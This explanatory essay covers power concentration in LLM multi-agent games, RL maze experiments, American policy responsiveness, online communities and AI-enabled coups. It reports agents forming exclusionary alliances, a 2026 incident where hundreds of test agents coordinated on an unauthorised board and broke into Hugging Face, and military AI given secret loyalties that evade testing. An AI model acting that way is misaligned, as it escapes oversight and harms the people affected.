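The stubborn agents in these tests have no more access to the others than any other agent does. But De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, which may differ from the majority's. A minority that posts more often, or that a platform promotes, could therefore have more influence than its size would suggest. The researchers did not test this case, which is the closest to Farm A and its forecast.

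In these experiments, an agent sees only how many others support each side of a question, so following the majority may be sensible. Agents with their own evidence might resist the majority longer, as the farms with rain gauges do in Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

### An alliance in a queue

Agents that start with the same resources can also become unequal because of their place in the starting order. In one test in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents, X, Y and Z, share a computer and start in that order. Each has $180 and a two-stage job. The stages take 6 and 4 hours, and finishing the first pays $500. The first 20 hours of computer time cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150.

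If the agents take turns, none of them finishes. Their three first stages use 18 cheap hours, and the 2 left are too few for a second stage. At the higher price, a second stage would cost $600, more than any of them has.

The rules let an agent that has just finished a stage move another agent to the front of the queue by going to the back itself. If X does this for Z, and Z does the same for X, they can run in the order X, Z, X, Z and both finish their jobs in exactly 20 hours. Y never gets a turn at the low price and can't afford one at the high price.

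Huang and colleagues ran six trials, and X moved Z forward in four of them. In several logs, X explained that it was creating an ally. It could not do Y the same favour because Y was already next in line. When the favours were free, X and Z tended to form the full alliance and leave Y unable to finish.

Judged by the number of finished jobs, the alliance would be an improvement, since two agents finish instead of none. But Y would have earned $500 for its first stage if everyone had waited their turn, and now it earns nothing. The test also shows that coalitions do not always restrain the strong, because X had the best position from the start and the alliance strengthened it.

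Huang and colleagues also studied groups with a formal leader. They report that once they marked one agent as an authority, the agents that acted after it consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. The leader needed no extra rights over resources, because the other agents deferred to it.

### Measuring power in a maze

Before LLM agents became common subjects for such experiments, researchers studied power with much simpler software. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, placed two learning agents in a small maze and calculated how useful each position was to them. They call this quantity POWER. It is the future reward that an agent can expect from a position, averaged over a large number of possible goals:

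POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the position of both agents, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from now on. The discount factor *γ* sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the first factor turns their total into an average per step.

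Suppose a lone agent has a goal that gives every cell a random value between 0 and 1. If the agent can only stay in one cell, its POWER is 1/2. If it can move to the better of two cells and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, and with three cells it is 3/4. More options bring more POWER, whatever the goal turns out to be. POWER therefore measures "power to". It captures power over another agent only indirectly, when one agent's position lowers the other's POWER.

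In the two-agent version, agent H represents a human and learns first, as if it were alone. Its behaviour then stays fixed while agent A, which represents an advanced AI, learns the best response. Harris and simonsdsuo gave the two agents unrelated goals but still found that positions with high POWER for A tended to have low POWER for H. For example, with H in the same cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction.

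The agents conflict because each one's reward depends on where both of them are. From a junction, A has more ways to reach a combination of positions that gives it a high reward. Since the goals are unrelated, that combination has no particular value for H. H can't adjust its plan, so A reduces H's prospects just by pursuing its own goal.

Harris and simonsdsuo measured the conflict as the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions, where −1 would mean that one always gains as the other loses:

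| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (*γ* = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (*γ* = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had more options when they stood apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, and A's POWER was then highest when A was close enough to trap H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly once *γ* rose above about 0.9, since trapping H benefits A only later.

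The design gives A a large advantage over H, because only A learns about the other agent's behavior. It also averages over random goals, which are unlikely to resemble those of people or commercial AI systems. The result is best read as showing that unrelated goals can be enough to cause conflict when agents affect the same surroundings and one can plan better than the other.

### Limits, fees and warnings

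Limiting what the strongest agent can do is the remedy with the best experimental support. Borah's boss differs from the king only in being subject to the $30 limit. Across six models, groups lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The group with the boss lasted longer in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, and the group with the king lasted longer in one. The limit made the greatest difference with GPT-5, whose groups survived 12 rounds instead of 3.8 and earned an average of $235 per agent instead of $46.

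Even with the limit, in most rounds GPT-5's boss took over three times as much from the pool as each worker did. The limit prevented a collapse, but the system drifted toward the boss's interests. The workers were still far better off than peasants under a king with no limit. A limit of $15 might also have protected the workers' share, but Borah did not test one.

Huang and colleagues instead charged $80 for moving another agent forward, and X and Z then cooperated only briefly. X finished its job, and Z finished only its first stage. The fee made the alliance less profitable, and Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopoly with it, but Y was no better off. X and Z had used 16 of the 20 cheap hours, and the remaining 4 were too few for Y's first stage, which would have cost $900 at the higher price. Reserving 6 cheap hours for each agent would have secured Y's first stage and its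 $500, although no agent could then have finished the whole job.

Telling agents to behave fairly seems to be less effective than changing the rules. Huang and colleagues found that simple warnings, for example against collusion, were often insufficient when agents still benefited from exploiting the situation and nothing in the environment prevented it. This fits the contrast between the boss and the king, where the limit worked without changing the agents' goals.

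Borah did not allow the remedies that human groups often use. The peasants could not talk to one another, punish the king or form a coalition, and they had no other pool to go to. The collapses therefore show what a king without limits may do to a group that cannot respond. If the peasants could have agreed to leave the king with nothing after one bad round, the same model might have behaved differently as king.

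### What role-played goals can show

An LLM agent's goals in these games come from its instructions and training, so a model cast as a king might imitate the kings in stories it was trained on rather than respond to the power itself. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o's groups still survived, and GPT-4o-mini's still collapsed almost at once. So the labels don't explain the results for these two models, although a model can still learn who is in charge from a neutral description of the rules.

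Borah also made the models' choices more random, to test whether the results depended on always using the most likely answer. GPT-4o-mini's groups collapsed under a king at every setting. GPT-4o's groups had all survived before, but one run in five collapsed at the two most random settings. So a dominant agent that usually restrains itself can still ruin a group by an occasional lapse, and a real system might run for far more than 12 rounds, which would give it more chances to lapse.

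The models' stated reasons are harder to interpret. Two people read 360 samples of this reasoning and judged whether each showed concern for the group or only for the agent's own earnings. GPT-4o's kings showed concern for the group in 90 percent of samples when they could not lie and in 50 percent when they could. Each percentage is based on only about ten samples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

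The goals in Chen and colleagues' study come even more directly from the researchers, who wrote the extremist agents' positions and told the agents never to change them. The study shows how other agents respond to a stubborn one, but not how often an AI agent would become stubborn by itself. Borah's finding that kings take more has the same limit. It supports the claim that some models use power for themselves when a game offers it, but Gemini's king shows that this depends on the model.

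Changing one agent's rights while keeping the model and the rest of the game the same can show what effect those rights have in that game. Such comparisons don't yet provide much evidence about agents of different ability, because Borah, Chen and colleagues, and De Marzo and colleagues all ran every agent in a group on the same model. Farm A might have a better model than its neighbours as well as a better position. To measure the model's contribution, a researcher would have to let a strong model and a weak one bargain for different owners, then swap the models and see how much of the gain follows the stronger one.

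## Records of governments, online communities and deployed AI agents

Laboratory experimenters decide who has power and usually know what each participant wants, but researchers who study a real government have to infer both from records. The most direct way to look for drift in a government is to check whose wishes it follows when its richer and poorer citizens disagree.

### Whose wishes American policy follows

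*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated the share in favour among people with a median income, whom they treat as average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they use as a stand-in for the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

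Average and affluent citizens often want the same things. If both favour a change and it happens, nobody can tell from that case whose support mattered. Gilens and Page therefore put all the groups into one equation:

chance of adoption = constant + *b*<sub>1</sub> × average citizens' support + *b*<sub>2</sub> × affluent citizens' support + *b*<sub>3</sub> × balance of interest groups.

Each coefficient *b* estimates how far the chance would move if one group's position changed and the others stayed the same. The results look very different from those for each group alone:

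| | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient in the joint equation |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page estimate that when support among affluent citizens rises from 20 to 80 percent and the other groups stay neutral, the chance that a policy is adopted rises from about 18 to 45 percent. The chance rises from 16 to 47 percent when interest groups go from strongly opposed to strongly favourable, but it stays at about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens are in favour.

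Average citizens still often get what they want because affluent citizens want it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence". In Barry's terms, these outcomes would usually reflect average Americans' luck rather than their power.

Even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly favoured a policy change, it failed 44 percent of the time. Gilens and Page's full equation accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in policy outcomes. They suggest that their measures may be too crude, or that much of policymaking may depend on something else.

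### Who wins when majorities disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, took the same 1,779 questions and simply counted majorities. Most median earners and most affluent people were on the same side in 1,594 cases, or 89.6 percent. The remaining 185 cases turned out as follows:

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent majority in favour, middle majority against | 40 | 67 | 107 |
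| Middle majority in favour, affluent majority against | 20 | 58 | 78 |

When the affluent and the middle class disagreed, the affluent got their way in 98 cases and the middle class in 87, a split of 53 to 47 percent. Branham and colleagues point out that this is too close to even to rule out chance. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, found the same split and argued that it contradicts the claim that average citizens generally lose such disagreements.

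A government that ignored both groups would still have given the middle more than half the wins, because American institutions make change difficult and the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. Only 60 of the 185 disputed proposals passed. If every proposal had had the same 32 percent chance, whoever supported it, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87. The actual result was the reverse, so the affluent won about 11 more disputes over 22 years than they would have under such a government.

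That advantage is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. Proposals that most affluent people favoured but most middle-income people did not passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when the preferences were reversed, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Some of the cases also overlap. Bashir found at least nine survey questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate win for the affluent.

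A few policies can still matter a great deal. Branham and colleagues classified most of the disputed policies by ideology and found that the affluent obtained 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones against the wishes of the middle. The middle obtained no conservative changes against the wishes of the affluent. But one of the changes the affluent won expanded access to the abortion pill RU-486.

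Counting majorities also ignores how large they are. Branham and colleagues found that when majorities of both groups agreed on a policy, it was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the affluent supported it more than the middle did. The count treats such cases as agreement, while Gilens and Page's equation uses the difference in support, which may partly explain why the two methods give such different impressions.

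### Can the equation separate the two groups?

The equation has to separate the effects of average and affluent support, which almost always move together. Their correlation in the raw data is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always did. Gilens and Page believed that survey errors had inflated this figure, because a survey that happens to reach too many supporters of a policy may do so at every income level. After correcting for such errors, they estimated the correlation at 0.78.

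Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had a coefficient of about 0.4, and more than 20 percent of the estimates were still close to zero. But his simulation had two flaws. He turned a continuous outcome into "adopted" or "not adopted" after setting the coefficients, which reduced the true value from 0.41 to 0.30. He then kept only about 5 percent of the artificial datasets, and in these the estimates averaged 0.11. Without these two steps, the method gives an estimate near zero less than 1 percent of the time. A high correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't push them toward zero.

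The correction for survey error is a more serious weakness. The political scientist Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, shows that the results depend heavily on the size of the correction, which nobody can know exactly. He thinks Gilens and Page's estimate of the shared error is almost certainly too high. Without the correction, the equation gives coefficients that Gilens and Page consider implausible.

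In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens had also tried to separate the groups by keeping only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This left 723 policies for people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles. The coefficient was 0.02 for the poorer group and 0.46 for the richer one, so the government again seemed to follow only the affluent.

Enns's main criticism is that this selection can create the very pattern it seems to reveal. Suppose there are four proposals:

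| Proposal | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a business tax | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Sign a trade treaty | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Raise a pension | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 70% | 50% | 40% |

For the tax cut and the treaty, which the affluent like more, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points as support among the poor rises by 20. The same is true of the pension and the minimum wage, which the poor like more. Across all four proposals, however, the poor seem to have no influence, because the average chance of adoption is 40 percent at every level of their support, from 30 to 70 percent. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears when we combine the groups.

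No analysis of the four proposals in the table can show whether the poor have any influence. The chance of adoption is exactly 15 percent plus half the support among the affluent, which is what we would see if the government ignored the poor completely. But the figures fit equally well if each point of support among the poor adds half a point to the chance of adoption, and proposals of the kind the affluent prefer have a 20-point head start for some other reason.

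Gilens's data have the same problem in a less extreme form. When Enns allowed for a head start of this kind, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He then created artificial governments whose true responses he knew, and corrected for the paradox by trimming the data so that both kinds of proposal had the same spread of support:

| Whose wishes the artificial government follows | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
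|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly the same in every case. Enns therefore concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds to people with low or middle incomes.

The uncorrected method also gives results that are hard to believe. Researchers who applied it to American men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or moved against them, although women are more than half the population and more likely than men to vote. Enns applied it to political parties and found no sign over two decades that policy responded to Democrats or independents.

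### How much the criticism changes

In the real data, as in the table, proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Proposals with a gap in this direction pass more often than others with the same affluent support, but most affluent people did not want this cut.

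In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion, since the rich still seemed to have more influence than others. Enns answered that many people had taken literally the claim that ordinary voters have no influence, and that the claim left those voters with nothing they could do.

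The source of the head start matters for the argument about drift. If business groups cause it, they are the powerful members of the system, and affluent citizens are merely lucky to agree with them more often. Gelman describes another way the affluent might be lucky. Differences between Republican and Democratic states follow the views of upper-income voters more closely than those of lower-income voters. A politician's positions may therefore resemble those of richer constituents even if the politician pays them no special attention.

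Enns and Gilens had earlier debated how much policy would change if the groups had equal influence. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that even where middle and affluent support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data. Equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the proposals. Those 20 outcomes are not far from the 11 disputes counted above.

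None of these studies observes the very rich. Enns notes that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together reach the 90th income percentile. Gilens and Page argue that people at that level are still a useful guide to what the rich want. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. In their view, a crude proxy understates the influence of the rich. Enns rejects the proxy. If billionaires want something that both teachers and factory workers oppose, neither the equation nor the count of majorities would reveal their influence.

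### Other votes and other countries

Some studies use actual votes instead of opinion surveys. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), cited by Enns, compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer areas had less representation. In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer examined 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015, considering party as well as income, and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent.

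Schakel (2021) found that policy in the Netherlands followed affluent citizens more closely than poorer ones, and Mathisen (2022) found the same in Norway. Private money plays a smaller part in elections in both countries, which would suggest that campaign money is not the only cause. But Enns lists both studies among those that followed Gilens's approach, so they may share its flaw.

Judged by who gains from taxes and public spending, however, governments in rich democracies largely serve the economic interests of the middle class, and they have continued to do so as incomes became more unequal. The rich have little influence over redistribution beyond what they gain when parties that represent them join a government. These results needn't contradict the survey studies, which compare policy with what people say they want. People may want policies that do not benefit them financially.

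### Wikis that outgrow their founders

Online communities leave much more complete records than governments do. A wiki, a website that its readers can edit, stores every change along with the name of the account that made it. Shaw and Hill (2014) used such records in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* to test the iron law of oligarchy, the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that even democratic parties and unions come under the control of a few leaders as they grow.

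Shaw and Hill followed 683 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host for communities that write about subjects such as games and television series. Most users of a wiki can edit its pages, but only administrators can block users or protect a page from changes. As the wikis gained contributors, Shaw and Hill found that:

- they became less likely to appoint new administrators
- the existing administrators did more of the work on pages about how the wiki was run
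- administrators undid more edits by experienced contributors

The findings support Michels's law. A small group of early members kept most of the formal authority as the community grew. For example, if 3 of a wiki's 10 contributors are administrators and it grows to 300 contributors without appointing more, the share of contributors with a say in who gets blocked falls from 30 percent to 1 percent.

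This is good evidence that power became more concentrated, but weaker evidence of drift. Administrators who undo experienced contributors' edits may be imposing their own taste, or they may be keeping a growing site consistent in a way that most contributors want. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the contributors wanted. Administrators also can't easily stop contributors from leaving, and the licence on a wiki's text usually lets those who leave copy it and start again elsewhere.

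### Power in proportion to tokens

Some online communities run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Members vote with tokens that they can buy and sell, and each member's votes are proportional to the tokens they own, so wealthier members can buy more voting power.

*Dissecting the DAO* (Chainalysis, 2022) analysed ten large decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) and found that in several of them, less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger et al., 2023) also found highly concentrated voting rights in a study of 21 DAOs. The figures are approximate because one person can hold tokens in many accounts, while a single exchange account may hold tokens for thousands of customers. They also measure only how many votes someone could cast, and a large holder who never votes, or who wants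 what everyone else wants, does not shift the organisation's goals.

In 2020, a large token holder came into conflict with the rest of the community on Steem, a blockchain for a social network whose users earned tokens for their posts. Token holders elected twenty main operators, who ran the system and decided which version of its software to use. Steemit, the company behind the network, had owned a large block of tokens since the launch, and its managers had said they would use them to develop the network and not to vote.

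In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit and the tokens it held. The elected operators feared that he would use the tokens to take control, so they changthe software to prevent them from being used to vote. In early March a wave of new votes replaced all twenty operators, and the new ones lifted the restriction. Many of the votes came from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which used their customers' tokens. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes.

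The voting rule helps explain why the operators lost every place at once. Each token holder could vote for up to thirty candidates, giving each candidate the full weight of their tokens. Suppose one bloc has 40 votes, three others have 20 each, and every bloc supports its own twenty candidates. The largest bloc then wins all twenty places with 40 percent of the votes. If places were proportional to votes, it would win eight.

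Both sides used agenda control, so the case involved more than an owner breaking rules that the community followed. The elected operators removed their main opponent's votes by changing the software without asking the token holders. Sun's side regained those votes by replacing the people who chose the software. Sun regarded the freeze as an attack on property he had bought, while the operators regarded the votes as a broken promise.

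In March 2020 the losing side, a large part of the community, left and launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain with the same posts and balances, except that it gave no tokens for Steemit's holdings. People who leave a community usually give up what they have built there, but these members could take most of it with them. In May, the people in control of Steem changed its software to seize tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had supported Hive. This was coercion, because it punished opponents by taking their property.

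Steem is closer than the wikis to a complete case of drift, because the conflict was open and the result changed as soon as the votes changed. Members could escape the new operators only by leaving. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens. Vitalik Buterin (2021), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, used the Steem case in *Moving beyond coin voting governance* to warn that people can hold voting power without having a stake in the outcome. The exchanges voted, but their customers would have borne much of the loss if the tokens had become worthless.

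### A thousand agents in one incident

Records of deployed AI agents that influence one another are still rare. In the largest known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

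METR found that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, so they could influence one another. That total, an average of about 58 per agent, doesn't show how concentrated the influence was. A handful of agents might have written most of them, and a message that no agent acts on has no influence. To measure influence weights like those in DeGroot's model, a researcher would have to know which messages each agent read and what it would have done without them.

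The last part is especially difficult because the agents had a common origin, and agents that share a model and a task may act alike without influencing each other. If each of 1,200 similar agents had a 58 percent chance of joining an attack independently of the others, about 700 would join even if none of them read a message.

The incident is also a weak test of the argument for drift, which depends on the stronger agents wanting something different from the weaker ones. METR concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from attempts to understand how the test was scored, an aim all the agents could share. The clearest difference in goals was between the agents and the people they affected. The case is therefore important for safety, but it doesn't show whether a powerful agent would turn a group toward its own goals against the other agents' wishes.

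### What records leave open

All these records are hard to interpret when stronger and weaker members happen to want the same thing. Majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 American proposals, so the other nine-tenths are of little use for determining which group has power. When all the agents in a group come from the same developer, there may be no disagreement to observe.

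Researchers also see only the proposals that somebody raised. Gilens and Page's list is wider than the agenda of Congress because it includes anything a polling organisation asked about. But it contains few narrow tax breaks or subsidies for individual firms, where a single interest group may have the most influence. Even within the list, Gilens and Page can't tell whether Congress rejected a failed proposal or never considered it, so non-decisions are hard to identify.

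Cause and effect may also run the other way. Gilens and Page describe a study by Mark Smith of 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber often got what it wanted, but Smith did not treat this as proof of influence. A lobby that chooses issues on which it expects to win will have a good record even if it changes nothing. Campaign contributions can be misread in a similar way. Fred McChesney argued that politicians extract some of them by threatening to harm businesses, rather than receiving them as bribes. Those payments would then be evidence of the politicians' power over the businesses.

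Powerful groups can also shape public opinion. Gilens and Page compare each survey with what the government did afterwards, so the answers can't be a reaction to a policy that had already passed. But interest groups and politicians may have spent years persuading the public before the survey. Such persuasion would raise the agreement between average and affluent citizens, which would appear in the equation as shared preference.

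Referendums can help with some of these problems. One reader of Gelman's exchange with Enns suggested looking at Switzerland, where voters can challenge a law that parliament has passed. If voters reject the law, and poorer voters oppose it more strongly than richer ones, parliament was probably closer to the wishes of the rich. This method compares real decisions by parliament and voters, although campaign spending may have affected both.

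Enns also recommends field experiments, which can settle the direction of cause and effect. Kalla and Broockman (2015) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between lawmakers and local supporters. They randomly chose which offices would learn that these supporters were campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew this. Because the choice was random, neither coincidence nor the officials' earlier opinions can explain the difference. The experiment shows that donors get better access, but not whether the meetings changed any policy.

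## Arguments about advanced AI: what it would change

No record can show how a government would behave if it no longer needed its citizens to work, fight or staff its offices, because every government so far has needed them. Some AI researchers argue that advanced AI could end this need and remove a check on the powerful. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to cooperate with them.
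2. Those people could refuse, which limited what rulers and owners could do.
3. AI will be able to do the same work and will not refuse.
4. Unless something else limits them, rulers and owners will then be freer to pursue their own goals.

In Emerson's terms, the powerful would depend less on everyone else, who would still depend on them as much as before. There is good historical evidence for the first step and some for the second. The third is a forecast, and the fourth depends on what other limits exist.

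### Why cooperation limits the powerful

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. They also cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Scholars still debate how much conscription, for example, contributed to democracy.

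A simple calculation shows how the need for cooperation can stop a plan. Suppose a general wants to overthrow the government, and each officer he needs has a 2 percent chance of refusing and exposing him:

| Officers the plan needs | Chance that none refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

If obedient AI systems replaced 90 of 100 officers, the plan's chance of getting past this obstacle would rise from 13 to 82 percent. These figures assume that officers decide independently, but real officers are more willing to join if others seem likely to, and a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. The need for many people is therefore a weaker check than the table suggests, so replacing them with AI would remove less protection.

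### Four kinds of work to replace

The sociologist Michael Mann divided the sources of social power into ideological, economic, military and political. His list sorts power by where it comes from, not by how it works on other agents, so it helps to show whose cooperation AI would have to replace:

| Source of power | People it has depended on | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Workers, who also spend their wages as customers | AI labour |
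| Military | Soldiers and police | Autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Ideological | Teachers, writers, journalists and campaigners | AI that produces and spreads messages |
| Political | Officials and taxpayers | AI administration and taxes on AI profits |

The four sources of power are fairly separate. A senior official may be neither rich nor famous, and a billionaire can't give orders to troops. But money, force and persuasion can all influence a government, so power from those sources tends to concentrate there. A government can also redistribute the other three kinds of power, which makes control of it especially worth defending.

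The evidence that AI is replacing people is uneven. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Forecasts also vary widely. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to the automation of all occupations until 2116.

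The evidence is strongest for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A politician might therefore need fewer human campaigners. But the result doesn't show that persuasive AI concentrates power. If Farm A and a rival forecaster each used an equally persuasive AI, their influence could cancel out, as it does for two equally trusted stubborn agents in the opinion models. A's power would grow only if it had the better AI or controlled what its neighbours heard. Persuading someone to donate is also a much smaller change than persuading them to adopt new goals.

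### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power and nobody plans to take it. In their account, the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken both people's control over these systems and the systems' dependence on people.

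Suppose the valley council is considering a clinic that costs 10 units a year. Healthier farmers would produce 60 units more, and the council takes a quarter of their output in tax, so it would collect 15 and come out 5 ahead. Once machines do most of the farm work, the clinic would add only 8 units of output and 2 of tax, and the council would lose 8. It might still build the clinic because its members care about the farmers or want their votes. Automation removes the council's financial reason to build it, and how much that matters depends on how strong its other reasons are.

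Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves, harmful ones might survive. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, the text became training data for later models, and other companies' models easily fell into the same behaviour. This shows that a pattern can spread through AI systems. However, the behaviour did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

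If the economy no longer needed workers, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on taxing their earnings. This may be too pessimistic, since pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments and still have considerable political influence. But their governments still need other citizens to work, so their position may not show what would happen if governments needed no workers at all.

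People could also become richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If an economy grew tenfold while people's share of its income fell from 60 to 12 percent, their income would still double. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment requires far weaker assumptions, and ordinary measures of prosperity would not reveal it.

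### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares a future AI economy to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens. Such states often do little to improve ordinary people's lives, and Drago expects governments and companies that rely on AI profits to face similar incentives. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison, so the evidence about oil states matters to both arguments.

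That evidence is disputed. Many studies had found that authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democracies. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-dependent countries may differ from others in lasting ways that researchers haven't measured, and that bad government may itself cause dependence on oil. For example, a country whose rulers drive away other industries will depend more on its oil. When they used data from 1800 to 2006 and allowed for such lasting differences, they found no sign of a resource curse.

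Andersen and Ross replied that this may be correct for the years before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse has existed since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries until governments gained control of those profits in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after that change. Others trace the pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI may depend on whether its profits go to governments or stay with companies.

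The comparison also needs a stronger claim than the best evidence supports. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. That suggests AI profits could help existing autocrats, but the worry about AI is also that established democracies would stop serving citizens who can still vote. In an earlier draft, Haber and Menaldo (2008) reported that countries dependent on oil and minerals were not more likely to see democracy undermined. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway, which is oil-rich and democratic, and the Congo, which is mineral-rich and badly governed, differ in too many other ways for the contrast between them to show what protected Norway.

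Advanced AI could also have a larger effect than oil, because it might replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs. But its effect could be smaller, because oil keeps much of its value in the ground, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition drives down the price of AI, much of the benefit may go to customers, leaving little rent for anyone to live on.

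### Coups with AI workers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more deliberate route in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think a small group could use AI that surpasses top human experts to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. The most likely leaders would be heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI projects. The group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking.

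80,000 Hours describes several ways a leader could gain control of a state's military AI. The state might openly train its systems to obey the head of government over the law. Hackers might take control of them, or a developer might give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave as intended in tests but serve the developer when it matters. If those systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

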